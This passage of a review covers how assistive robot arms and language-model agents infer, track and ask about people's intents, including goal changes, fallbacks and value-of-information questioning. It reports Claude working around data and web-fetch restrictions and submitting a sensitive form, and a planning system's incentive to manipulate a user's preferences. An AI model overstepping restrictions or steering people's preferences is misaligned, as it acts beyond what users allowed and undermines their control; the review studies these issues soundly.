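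Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 30 recipes, which give 870 ordered pairs of an old and a new recipe. They simulated three kinds of people. The first never changed recipe. The second changed once, at a random point, and made no mistakes. The third also changed once but had a 10% chance of making a mistake at every step. A task took 28.7 steps on average, and the person took about half of them, so roughly three quarters of the runs with the third kind should have included at least one mistake.

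For both kinds of person who changed recipe, the new method settled on the right recipe sooner than Jain and Argall's filter, was right more of the time and wasted fewer steps. When the person kept to one recipe, both methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the same point, halfway through the task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency test, because the new method also chose actions that revealed the person's goal, while the filter inferred goals only from observation.

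The only test on a physical robot was a single demonstration in which one of the researchers played the person. The researcher started a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the filter didn't detect it until the final step. The demonstration shows that the method can run on a real robot, but not how well it would work for people who don't know how it operates.

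The method also requires a complete goal bank. If the person switches to a recipe that isn't in the bank, the consistency test may correctly detect a change. But the robot then discards past actions until the rest fit a recipe it knows. It will nearly always find one, since a single ingredient fits several recipes, and so mistake the unknown goal for a known one.

Jain and Argall's filter has the same limitation, because its transition step moves probability only between known goals. If someone gives up on the bowl and steers towards the sponge, the belief in the cup rises to 0.948 and stays there. Situational confidence could reveal the poor fit if the system estimates it from recent movements rather than the whole path.

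### Five reasons for a change of direction

When someone steering towards the cup suddenly pushes towards the bowl, they may have a new goal, but there are other explanations. They call for different responses:

| What happened | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | The person decides to take the bowl instead | Help with the bowl and discount the earlier pushes |
| New subgoal | The bowl is in the way, so they move it first | Help with the bowl, then return to the cup |
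| Mistake | Their hand slips | Keep helping with the cup |
| Discovery | They notice that the cup is too small for their soup | Help with the bowl, and reinterpret the earlier pushes as a search for something to hold soup |
| Change caused by the assistant | The arm keeps drifting towards the bowl, so they settle for it | Don't count the outcome as a correct prediction |

The first push towards the bowl can look the same in all five cases. Later movements reveal two of them, because a person who made a mistake usually corrects it, and a person pursuing a subgoal returns to the cup afterwards. The other three can look the same to the end.

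Ordinary tasks often have subgoals. In a user study by Jeon and colleagues, participants made a dessert by stabbing a marshmallow on one plate, scooping it through icing on another and dipping it in rice on a third. A filter that treats each plate as a goal would infer that the person changed their mind twice, although they had one plan throughout. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people often keep a goal while changing the actions they use to reach it. A system that represents both the dessert and its steps could keep its belief that the person is making the dessert while the current step changes.

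A person's requests may change because they have discovered what they already wanted or because they now want something else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes models of the first case, where a person has stable preferences but learns them only gradually. The assistant can then treat those preferences as a fixed target, even when the requests change. If the preferences themselves change, there is no fixed target, and someone has to decide whether the old or the new ones should count.

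### When the person announces the change

People who use a language-model agent can tell it that they have changed their minds, so it doesn't have to infer the change from their behaviour. But the agent still has to stop relying on what they said before. In two experiments from 2026, language models often failed to do this.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three things a user can do during a conversation. A *reveal* adds a detail that was true all along, such as "I am vegan", and leaves the intent unchanged. A *revision* changes the intent by replacing a detail, such as New York with Brooklyn. A *switch* changes the intent by changing the task, for example from finding a restaurant to booking it.

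They turned existing test problems into conversations by working backwards. The original problem became the user's final request, so its original answer still applied, and the earlier turns contained details or tasks that the user later replaced. Each conversation had two reveals, two revisions and two switches. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved when it received the whole problem at once, followed by the percentage it solved in conversation.

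| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

The mathematics results are the most striking, because the models solved nearly all of these problems when they received them whole. The software results are less certain because there were only 50 problems, and GPT 5.5's drop amounts to three of them. Three other models fell to zero on this test, partly because of a limit on the number of tool calls, which GPT 5.1, for example, easily used up.

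These conversations mix new details with changed ones, so they don't show how much of the loss came from outdated information. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to separate the effect of outdated information from that of a long conversation. Simulated users replaced some details and withdrew others. The test included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request directly, compared with 18% to 26% after the heaviest revisions.

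The number of turns alone doesn't explain this drop. On a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, the average score was 0.778 for a single request, 0.469 for a conversation in which the user made revisions, and 0.734 for a conversation of the same length without revisions.

Zhang and colleagues then tried several remedies on conversations of medium difficulty, where the unaided model scored 0.367. Two existing tools that compress the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can keep both an old detail and its replacement, so the model still has to work out which one applies. A separate tracker that kept a list of current requirements scored 0.467. It removed withdrawn requirements and any conclusions that depended on them.

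Giving the model the correct final requirements raised the score to 0.549, still far below 0.778. The old conversation was still present, and supplying the current intent was not enough to undo its effect. The models resemble the robot arm with a static belief in this respect, although the cause is different. In a separate test with live tools, the loss did not appear when the simulated user restated the final request at the end.

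Both experiments used simulated users and models that newer ones have since replaced. In the hardest setting of Zhang and colleagues' calibration run, conversations averaged 37 turns, and the simulated users discarded up to five values for each detail. Most people would probably revise a request less than that, so the results are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often it affects users.

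An agent may also have acted on the old request before the user revises it. If someone says "keep the duplicate rows" after the agent has deleted them from a spreadsheet, updating the agent's belief about what the user wants won't restore them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) criticizes existing agent designs for assuming that the user's role ends with the first request and ignoring whether the agent's actions are reversible. It proposes a permanent two-way channel through which the user can revise the goal while the agent is working.

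### When the assistant causes the change

In a goal-transition model, the chance that the person changes their goal doesn't depend on what the machine does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model assigns a probability to each possible next step in the form

P(next situation, next preferences | situation, preferences, system's action)

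The system's action can therefore change the person's preferences as well as the world. This gives a system that plans ahead a reason to make people easier to satisfy.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the total, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where there are two possible sets of preferences and the change is permanent. If the person's average long-run satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

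Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. A system that looks only one step ahead may prefer clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences also fails. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

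Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. In Bob's case, the system can never act. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that one can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad, because the same numbers could describe someone who dislikes exercise until they take it up.

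Assistive robots can have this kind of influence within a single task, as when policy blending pulled people to the wrong goal in Zurek and colleagues' study. If a person gives in and takes the object the arm was heading for, the system will record a correct prediction, and if it learns from its records, it will pull just as hard next time. Ghose and colleagues cite methods in which robots deliberately guide people towards safer or more precise goals, but object that these don't suit people who already know what they want.

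Kanwal and Tran argue that designers can't avoid influencing preferences, because people partly form them through interaction. Even asking someone what they want can affect the answer. Making a choice can also change a person's preferences, mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. That is also when an assistant's guess is likely to have the most effect. Kanwal and Tran add that some influence is legitimate, as in education or the treatment of addiction. They therefore propose that designers govern how preferences develop, so that people are protected from manipulation and would endorse the changes on reflection. This doesn't fully answer Carroll and colleagues' problem, since Bob might sincerely endorse his new beliefs.

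Their argument also casts doubt on the baseline used by Carroll and colleagues, who define influence as a departure from how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to establish in practice. It is easier to establish for a robot arm, because designers can give the person full control and see where they go. If people who set out for the bowl end up with the cup more often when the arm helps, the assistance is probably changing what they settle for.

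## What to do when no intent can be relied on

An assistive system that has no intent it can rely on still has to respond to the next push of the joystick. That response is its *fallback*. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) lists withdrawing, asking a human and exploring as possible responses to uncertainty. Asking is often the best choice, but it takes the person's time, and the system may have to act before the answer comes. So it also needs fallbacks that work without an answer. Each of these depends on an assumption and can do harm if that assumption is false.

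| Fallback | What it assumes | A case where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control back | The person can manage alone | Someone can't steer the arm well enough to eat |
| Ignore the input and continue | The input was a slip and the plan is right | The person was trying to keep a cup upright |
| Stop | Staying still is safe | The arm is holding a tilted kettle of boiling water |
| Withhold a suggestion | The person loses little without it | They rely on the system to remind them to take a medicine |
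| Do something useful under several goals | The true goal is one of them | Moving the cup aside knocks the sponge into hot oil |
| Give help that needs no goal | Some conditions hold whatever the person wants | A rule that keeps cups level prevents pouring |

### Handing control back

Zurek and colleagues' method returns control to the person as its confidence in every known intent falls. People using it did the unknown tasks about as well as they did without assistance, which is a good result only for someone who can manage without assistance.

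Many users of assistive arms can't finish a task on their own when the arm hands back control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews in which users of such arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. If the arm hands back control halfway to the plate, these users may not get the food.

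Whether to return control to the person depends as much on the machine's situation as on the person's skill. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, simulated a spacecraft landing with a pilot that made a random move half the time. This pilot crashed in 79% of landings alone and in 4% with the best of their assistants. Returning full control to such a pilot during the descent would usually cause a crash, even if the assistant could not infer where the pilot wanted to land.

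Sinha and colleagues warn that if a robot hands back control too readily, it can cause delays and overwhelm the people who have to take over. They also doubt that uncertainty alone will identify every dangerous situation, so a robot that hands over only when it is uncertain will sometimes keep control when it shouldn't.

### Ignoring the input and continuing

A system can ignore an unexplained input when it learns, when it moves, or both. Bobu and colleagues' robot ignores such inputs only when it learns, so a push still moves the arm but hardly changes the robot's estimate of what the person wants. This is a fairly safe response to a slip of the hand, but if the push was a real correction, such as an attempt to keep a cup upright, the person has to keep making it.

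Ignoring a person's input is riskier while the robot is moving. In a study by Javdani and colleagues, people steered a fork towards a piece of food, and a camera sometimes got the food's location slightly wrong. The assistance then kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. The researchers suggest detecting this conflict and reducing the assistance.

Repetition helps to tell a slip from a correction. If each push has a one-in-ten chance of being a slip in a certain direction, the chance of five such slips in a row is 1 in 100,000. After several pushes in the same direction, continuing with the plan is hard to justify unless the person is known to pull to one side.

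### Stopping

Stopping is a physical action with its own consequences, even though it seems the most cautious fallback. In a test described in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller did not account for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller did account for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt was only 5.3 degrees.

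Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that delivers a container twice, once empty and once full of water. Each time, someone walks in front of the robot and it has to stop. Its usual stop works when the container is empty but throws water at the person when the container is full. A gentler stop takes longer, so the robot has to begin it earlier. By the time the robot detects the danger, it may have no safe response left.

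Even a gentle stop can leave things in a dangerous state. If a robot arm freezes while pouring boiling water, the kettle stays tilted and the water keeps flowing. The safe response is to tilt the kettle back, put it down and only then stop. To do this, the robot must recognize that it is holding a kettle of hot water and identify where it can put it down, but it doesn't need to infer what the person wanted the water for.

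Tsai and colleagues call a good outcome of this kind *safe noncompletion*, meaning that the robot leaves the task unfinished without causing harm. They argue that a robot's safety duties should outlast the task that created them. If a new request arrives while the robot is carrying a hot drink, it should secure the drink first. It should also do so when the system decides that it has misread the person's intent, even though the system can discard its belief about the cup immediately.

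Their paper argues for a research programme and relies partly on thought experiments, so it doesn't show how often stopping goes wrong in homes. The water test still shows that a stop that is safe with one load may be unsafe with another.

Stopping partway through a task can also be a problem for software agents. An agent that stops after deleting half the duplicate rows in a spreadsheet leaves a file that is neither the original nor fully cleaned. Stopping is much safer if the agent first saved a copy it can restore.

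An agent may also fail to stop when something blocks it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its language model Claude worked around restrictions on data and on its own tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A restriction is often a sign that the person's request doesn't cover the next step, so it is a natural place to stop. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Because they come from tests and internal use, they are evidence that agents sometimes carry on when blocked, but not of how often customers' agents do.

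### Withholding a suggestion

A system that makes suggestions can stay silent when it is unsure. The person then does the task without it, as they would have anyway. But silence does harm if they have come to rely on the system, for instance to remind them to take a medicine.

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of having a phone agent do nothing when its confidence is low. The agent predicts what a person will want to do next from their recent tasks, the time and a profile of their habits. A language model then gives each prediction a confidence score from 0 to 1, based on whether the person is likely to want the task and whether the description is specific enough to carry out. The agent discards predictions that score below a threshold. In the experiment, it carried out the rest on a simulated phone. The last two columns below are calculated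 from the published percentages.

| Threshold | Predictions executed | Success rate when executed | Successes per 100 predictions | Failures per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.7% | 22.7 | 77.3 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 29.4% | 11.8 | 28.2 |
| 0.80 | 14% | 34.6% | 4.8 | 9.2 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the agent avoids 49 failures but loses 11 successes, so about 18% of the discarded predictions would have succeeded. It avoids most of those failures simply by executing fewer predictions. Executing 40 predictions chosen at random would have produced about 9 successes, and selecting them by confidence score raised this to nearly 12.

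Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose the harm from every failure is the same fraction of the value of a success. If that fraction is below 0.22, the agent does best by executing everything. A threshold of 0.60 is best between 0.22 and 0.36, and 0.80 is best between 0.36 and 0.53. Above 0.53, the best of these policies is to make no suggestions. The fraction may be below 0.22 for a wrong playlist, but it is far above 0.53 for a payment to the wrong person.

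The scores are also too high to read as probabilities. The scoring model's instructions describe predictions scored 0.80 or more as safe to suggest, yet almost two thirds of those predictions failed. Better knowledge of the person's intent would fix only some of these failures. When Yan and colleagues gave the agent the true intent, it still completed only 47.6% of the tasks, because operating the phone was difficult.

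The 22.7% baseline is slightly uncertain. Yan and colleagues name one pair of models for the threshold test, but they report 22.7% for a different pair. Elsewhere, they report a success rate of 20.9% for the named pair. If 20.9% is the right baseline, the confidence score helped a little more than the table suggests.

In the intended product, the person confirms each suggestion before the agent acts, so a wrong one would usually take up only a moment of their attention. Yan and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the suggestions useful or intrusive, so they can't say how disruptive a wrong one would be.

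### Hedging between known goals

Instead of waiting until it is confident, a system can look for an action that helps with several goals at once. Javdani and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act", because the system first settles on one goal and only then assists. Theirs chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = Σ belief in goal × cost of taking the action and then finishing that goal

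Suppose the arm is some way from the table, with the cup 30 degrees left of straight ahead and the bowl 30 degrees right. Far from the goals, the cost function adds the same amount for each unit of distance. The best assistance is then the sum of equally long vectors, one pointing to each goal and weighted by the belief in that goal.

With a belief of 0.5 in each goal, the leftward and rightward parts cancel, and the arm moves straight ahead at 87% of full assistance. This helps the person reach either object. If the belief in the cup rises to 0.9, the arm keeps the same forward motion and also moves left at 40%. But if the arm is directly between the cup and the bowl, the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel completely at equal belief. The person then gets no help until they show a preference.

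Finding the exact best action would require planning for everything the system might learn later, which is too slow for a moving arm. Javdani and colleagues instead score each action as if the system will learn the true goal immediately afterwards. This approximation, known as *hindsight optimization*, lets the arm update its assistance 50 times a second, but it also means the arm never moves just to find out what the person wants. They consider this acceptable because the person's steering provides information throughout.

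Ten people with experience in robotics used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, both with hedging and with a form of policy blending that assists once the arm is near a predicted goal. Hedging was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021), but people felt less in control (p = 0.007). One said of hedging, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants also tended to prefer blending, though not significantly.

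In the other main experiment, which used a harder task, people steered a fork above one of three pieces of food with a commercial assistive arm. The arm's joystick controls only two directions of movement at a time. The analysis covers 22 people without disabilities. They succeeded more often with hedging than with blending (p = 0.0498) or no assistance (p = 0.021), and they were faster with hedging than with either (p < 0.001). They again felt less in control with hedging, but this time they ranked it above blending (p = 0.006).

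Hedging did well here because the hardest step, turning the fork to point downwards, was the same for every piece of food. This step came at the start, when the person's goal was least clear. The blending system lacked confidence in a goal 69% of the time, so it gave no help with this step, and one participant said that "most of the hard work was done by me."

A fully automatic mode, which chose the food itself, was even faster. But participants tended to prefer steering without any help, and one complained that the automatic mode ignored the marshmallow they wanted. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a fallback serves the person.

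A robot can also hedge by staying out of a person's way. In another study, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. The hedging robot worked on boxes that the person was unlikely to need next and changed its plan as the person moved. People spent less time waiting and less time in collision with it than with a robot that settled on one prediction, but the results for total time were mixed.

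This hedging only covers goals on a fixed list. The sum in the formula has no term for a missing goal, so the system ignores how an action would hinder someone who has that goal. Suppose the sponge is 60 degrees to the left. However the system's belief changes, the assistance points between the cup and the bowl, never at the sponge. It is still useful at first, because moving towards the table helps with all three, but once the arm has passed the cup, the assistance pulls it back.

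Some actions help with every known goal but are dangerous for a missing one, so doing well on the known goals is no evidence that an action is safe for the missing one. In the earlier example, sliding the cup towards the person was worth 4 if they wanted the cup and 2 if they wanted the bowl, but −10 if they wanted the sponge. Hedging would still favour it over an action worth 5 for the cup and 0 for the bowl, because its average over those two known goals is 3 instead of 2.5.

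Hedging therefore makes sense if the cup and the bowl both explain the person's movements well. If β is low for both, hedging only makes the mistake milder.

### Small corrections that need no goal

A driver should avoid pedestrians wherever they are going. Schaff and Walter built an assistant around this idea. It adds a correction to each of the person's commands:

executed command = person's command + correction

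The assistant learns to make its average correction as small as possible while keeping a general safety score above a set level d. The safety score penalizes events such as crashing and doesn't depend on the person's goal. If its corrections didn't have to be small, the assistant could satisfy a rule against collisions by cancelling every command and staying still. This method is called residual policy learning because the assistant learns only the residual, which is the correction it adds to the person's input.

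Training balances the two aims with an adjustable weight λ:

loss = average size of correction + λ × (d − average safety score)

λ rises when the score is too low, giving safety more weight, and falls when the score is high enough, making the corrections smaller.

The assistant needed too much practice to train with people, so Schaff and Walter trained it with neural networks that imitated novices. They then tested one assistant on two tasks in a spacecraft game, landing between two flags and reaching a floating target. The assistant had no information about which task the person was doing. Sixteen people tried both tasks, and the assistant significantly improved every participant's success rate in each.

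This is strong evidence that an assistant can help without knowing the user's goal, but both tasks suit an assistant that keeps the craft stable, because a spacecraft has to be stable whether it is landing or reaching a target. In a third task, flying a simulated drone to a target, 11 of 16 people crashed significantly less often, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. People commonly noticed that the assistant overrode their commands to steady the drone, which made them run out of time.

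In a test with a simulated drone pilot, an assistant prevented nearly all crashes by restricting the pilot so much that it rarely reached its target. The pilot, which often repeated its previous command, reached the target in 68% of flights when alone and crashed in 23%. With the assistant, which was trained on that same pilot, it crashed in fewer than 1% of flights but reached the target in only 6%.

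The safety score can also reintroduce assumptions about intent. Schaff and Walter's score rewards low speed and level flight during training, which would count against someone who wanted to fly fast or do a roll. In a kitchen, the rule "keep every cup level" would conflict with wanting to pour, even though it seems to suit any goal. Designers using this fallback need to find conditions that suit everything a person might want, though they don't have to list it all.

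### Keeping outcomes within the person's reach

*Empowerment* is a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 using information theory:

empowerment = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later state)

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the actions provide about the resulting state. If a person can reliably reach any of eight objects, their empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If a box blocks four of the objects, their empowerment falls to 2 bits. An arm can restore the lost bit by moving the box, without information about which object the person wants.

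Empowerment also depends on reliability. Someone who can choose between two objects without error has 1 bit of empowerment. If they end up at the wrong one 11% of the time, they have half a bit. Steadying a trembling hand can therefore raise empowerment as much as clearing a path. Jeon and colleagues' training term, which kept different known goals within reach of the joystick, is a limited version of the same idea.

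Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) applied empowerment to assistance in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, compared it with goal inference, and found cases where it avoided failures caused by ambiguous or wrongly specified goals. Empowerment is hard to compute for continuous movement, so they used a simpler substitute in a user study with a simulated vehicle. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) later estimated a similar quantity with neural networks and applied it to a cooperative cooking game.

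*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to language models. Its programming assistant learns to write the predictable part of a piece of code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Predictable code reveals little about what the programmer wants, so writing it takes few decisions away from them. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. Programming suits the method because a programmer can easily delete a wrong suggestion, whereas pouring the wrong drink can't be undone.

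Keeping options open can also conflict with finishing a task. Before pouring water, a person might be able to fill any of four cups, which gives them 2 bits of choice. Pouring it into one cup removes that choice, even though the person wanted to fill that cup. An assistant that only maximized empowerment could therefore have a reason to delay the pour. Such an assistant is more useful for removing obstacles than for completing the last step.

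Giving one person more control can leave another with less. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this in small simulated worlds with more than one person. Assistants that increased one person's empowerment sometimes greatly reduced another's influence and rewards. Maximizing both people's empowerment reduced the problem but also lowered the assisted person's rewards. In a shared kitchen, a robot arm might clear the counter for one person by putting things on a shelf that another can't reach.

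Empowerment also depends on which outcomes the system can tell apart. If the arm's model doesn't represent the sponge, pushing the sponge off the table doesn't reduce the person's measured empowerment. If the model records the exact position of every crumb, it may count thousands of outcomes that nobody cares about. The designers still have to decide which differences in the world matter, even though they no longer have to list the person's possible goals.

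## When asking the person is worth it

None of these fallbacks reveals what the person wants. Asking them might, but answering takes their time and attention. The off-switch game assumed that waiting for the person has no drawback, but an arm that stops to ask a question interrupts the person's lunch, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

The standard rule compares the cost of a question with its *value of information*, which is the expected gain from learning the answer before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to language-model agents:

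value of a question = Σ P(answer) × value of the best action after that answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks if this value exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose in the kitchen, helping with the right object is worth 10, helping with the wrong one −20, and asking a question −1. The arm assigns probability 0.99 to the cup and 0.01 to the bowl.

acting = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7

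asking = 10 − 1 = 9

The answer would raise the value from 9.7 to 10, a gain of only 0.3, so the arm acts without asking. It would ask if its belief in the cup were below about 0.967.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the person wants neither object. If they say so, the arm hands back control, which is worth 0. The probabilities become 0.792 for the cup, 0.008 for the bowl and 0.2 for something else.

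acting = 0.792 × 10 + 0.208 × (−20) = 3.76

asking = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7

The answer is now worth 4.24, about 14 times the arm's estimate of 0.3, because that estimate leaves out the missing intent. With these payoffs, a 3.6% chance of a missing intent is enough to make asking the better choice.

The arm's estimate also gets worse the longer someone steers towards an object it doesn't represent, and the value it calculates for asking falls. After ten pushes towards the sponge, its belief in the cup was 0.99998, which gives the question a value of about 0.0005.

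*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change the system's belief, what the system has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. So the answer "neither" adds nothing to the value of a question if the arm can't represent it.

The rule has a practical advantage over a fixed confidence threshold because it accounts for the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing games in which a correct animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis 10, so the same doubt justified more questions about the diagnosis. Across these games, flight recommendations and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the right answer in the guessing games was always one of 100 listed animals or 15 listed diseases, so those games didn't test the rule on intents missing from the list.

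### Closed questions, open questions and revealing movements

The value of 7 for asking assumes that the person can say "neither". If the arm only asks "Cup or bowl?", someone who wants the sponge may answer "cup" because the cup is closer to the sponge, and the arm will then help with the wrong object.

| What the arm does | Value if the person wants the cup or bowl | Value if they want the sponge | Average |
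|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to the cup without asking | 9.7 | −20 | 3.76 |
| Asks "Cup or bowl?" and hears "cup" from someone who wants the sponge | 9 | −21 | 3 |
| Asks "Cup, bowl or neither?" | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Asks "What would you like?" but can't fetch a sponge | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Asks "What would you like?" and can fetch a sponge | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Asking the closed question without a "neither" option is worse than not asking, because it takes the person's attention and still allows the most serious mistake. Adding "neither" fixes this. An open question works even better if the arm can act on the answer.

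But open questions usually take more effort to answer. Someone who controls a robot arm by breathing through a tube can pick from a short list more easily than they can describe a sponge. If we subtracted 3 for the effort of answering the open question instead of 1, its value would fall from 9 to 7, no better than the list with "neither". The value of an open question is also harder to calculate, because the formula needs a probability for every possible answer. Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to closed questions for this reason.

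A robot arm can also learn about intent through *active disambiguation*, which means choosing movements that make the person's next input more informative. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) applies this to people who have to switch between control modes. Its algorithm selects the mode in which the person's next movement should reveal the most about their goal.

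For each direction, the algorithm simulates a short and a longer movement and updates the belief over the goals. It then computes

score = 0.5 × (highest probability × sum of the differences between goals × gap between the top two goals) + 0.5 × spread of the later changes

The first part measures how clearly a short movement would separate the goals. The second measures how differently their probabilities would change if the movement continued. The algorithm scores both directions along each axis and combines the scores for each control mode. If the cup is on the left and the bowl is on the right at the same height, moving sideways separates them but moving up or down does not, so the algorithm selects the sideways mode.

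In a pilot study with eight people, this significantly reduced button presses. It helped more with harder tasks and more limited controllers. Participants differed widely in how often they requested a mode from the algorithm, but they made most of their requests early in the movement.

If the person wants the sponge, this can make the arm confident sooner that they want the cup, as can other ways of gathering evidence about known goals. Pausing beside the cup would reveal more, because someone who wants the sponge would keep pushing left. But the arm can plan such a pause only if it allows for the possibility that the person wants neither the cup nor the bowl.

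### When the person hasn't decided yet

The value-of-information formula treats an answer as a report of something the person already wants. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is only one of several possibilities. It reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and classifies the gaps that systems assume in people's requests.

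If someone asks for a cup and any clean cup will do, the request is *underconstrained*. The arm can pick one, and asking which one would waste the person's time. If they want the blue cup but haven't said so, the request is *underexpressed*, and a diagnostic question such as "Which cup?" can reveal the preference they already have. If they want something to drink but haven't decided what, the request is *indeterminate*. They would accept some drinks and reject others, but they will form the preference only as they consider the options.

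When a person is undecided, asking them a question helps create the answer. Suppose the arm offers juice or water and the person picks juice. If it had offered tea or water, they might have picked tea and been just as satisfied. Ram and colleagues make the same point about design tools, where offering a different set of candidates would have led to a different intent. A system that records "this person wants juice" would therefore treat a choice it helped shape as a preference the person already had.

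They also warn that people who often accept a system's suggestions may come to believe the ideas were their own. Few of the systems they reviewed record which parts of an intent came from the person and which came from the system. Almost none distinguish a tentative preference from a firm decision, so a system may respond to "maybe juice" as promptly as to a definite request for juice.

These findings come from creative tools, and the review excluded systems used mainly for operational control. Someone steering a robot arm towards a sponge usually knows what they want, but someone using a language-model agent to plan a trip or draft a report is more likely to be undecided.

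Open questions avoid steering people towards a list, but people may leave out things they care about. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite research in which people often omitted objectives they later recognized as important. They therefore recommend that systems suggest possible goals and let people decide which to adopt. They also cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on equally relevant ones from an AI system. Asking the open question first and offering suggestions afterwards would take both findings into account, because the suggestions could remind people of goals they had left out without replacing their own answer.

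### Asking often enough to meet an error target

A value-of-information calculation is only as good as its probabilities, and language models are often overconfident. *Conformal prediction* works even if the probabilities are wrong. It uses past cases to turn them into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works in four steps:

1. The designers collect N calibration cases for which they know the right answer.
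2. They score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This score is the threshold q.
4. In a new case, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 80 cases and an error rate of 15%, q is the 69th lowest score. Suppose q is 0.8. The arm then keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.7 to the cup, 0.25 to the bowl and 0.05 to "neither", the arm keeps the cup and the bowl, so it asks the person. If the model gives 0.9 to the cup, the arm keeps only the cup, so it acts.

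The method works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 81 scores. The probability that it ranks in the lowest 69 is at least 69/81, or 85%, and when it does, the set contains the right answer. This argument doesn't depend on how accurate the model is.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that plan with language models. In their system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". If conformal prediction leaves more than one choice, the robot asks the person, who can supply a step the model didn't propose. For tasks with several steps, the score comes from the step where the model gave the right answer the lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

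In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. But KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

A robot with a poor model asks for help more often, so a system can have a valid guarantee and still be tiring to use. In another test, KnowNo planned for a mobile robot in an office kitchen and needed help in 67% of cases with its usual language model. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, it still met the 85% target but needed help in 86% of cases.

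The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. It also requires that the person answers correctly, the model's text input describes the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

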